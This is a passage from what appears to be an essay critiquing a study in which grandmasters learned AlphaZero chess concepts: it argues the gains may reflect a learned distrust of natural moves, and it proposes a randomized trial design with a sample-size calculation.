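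Suppose a grandmaster considers three moves in each puzzle, AlphaZero's move is always one of them, and the most natural of the three is right 25% of the time. Always playing the natural move would score 25%, or 13 of 52 puzzles. If the grandmaster sees the solutions and then avoids the natural move, picking one of the other two at random, the score would rise to 37.5%, or about 19 or 20 puzzles. More than half of the observed gain would then come from avoiding natural moves, not from learning any particular concept.

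In the journal article, Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the solutions may have primed the players to search for complex and counterintuitive moves in general. But they argue that players at this level routinely look for such moves anyway and so should be harder to prime than weaker players. Schut adds in the thesis that the participants were already used to working with chess engines, and that learning to look for engine-like patterns would be useful in itself because engines play better than people.

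Both replies have some merit. The grandmasters knew before the study that engines play surprising moves, and Kramnik had already studied AlphaZero's development in detail. But they would not have learned how the researchers selected these puzzles from their experience with engines, and they might have learned it from seeing a dozen solutions. The second reply changes the claim, because if the grandmasters became better at finding AlphaZero's moves in general, they learned something from AlphaZero, but the study would not show that they learned the concepts in the vectors.

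Schut and colleagues are also inconsistent about how much they have shown. In the journal article's abstract, they conclude that "machine-guided discovery and teaching is possible at the highest human level". In the abstract on their Oxford group's website, they call the human study preliminary and stress its small scale. In the article's main text, they describe the result as only a proof of concept, which is the better description.

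### A trial that could settle the question

In a convincing trial, researchers would pair concepts of similar difficulty and teach each player one concept from a pair, chosen at random. They would then test the player on both, without revealing which puzzles belonged to which concept. Learning to think like an engine should help players with both concepts, so only knowledge of the concept itself should give them an advantage on the one they had studied. Half of the players would study each concept in a pair, so any remaining difference in difficulty would cancel out.

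The test should also include positions where the natural move is best. Players who had merely learned to distrust natural moves would do worse on these. The test puzzles should come from different games and openings than the examples, so that players can't rely on remembering a particular pawn structure.

A strong engine could evaluate every legal move in advance, and any move almost as good as the best one would count as correct. Players would also write down their plans. Judges who did not know what each player had studied would compare these plans with the engine's line, so that a lucky first move would not count as understanding.

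Suppose players solve 46% of the puzzles for the concept they studied and 36% for the other concept. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, researchers need about 375 answers for studied concepts and 375 for unstudied ones, or roughly 30 players if each solves 12 puzzles per concept. If they instead split the players into two groups and tested each person on only one concept, they would need about 66 players per group, assuming a correlation of 0.1 between answers by the same person. Testing each player on both concepts requires fewer players because comparing a player's two scores removes differences in playing strength.

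Thirty players of world championship level are hard to recruit, but the trial could use ordinary grandmasters or strong masters to test whether prototypes teach a specific concept. Only the best players can help answer the separate question of whether the concept is new to them. The trial should also cover many concepts, because a result for one or two might not apply to the rest. Schut estimates that the original study tested only 10% of the concepts the researchers had found.

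The same trial could test the other ways of explaining a concept. Some players would receive only prototypes, others would also get a description or the concept's links in the graph, and another group could play their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies. Schut suggests this last method because players could find out why their preferred move fails. If the descriptions or links helped players solve more of the relevant puzzles than prototypes alone, those explanations would have captured something useful about the concept. A second test several weeks later would show whether players had retained the concept.
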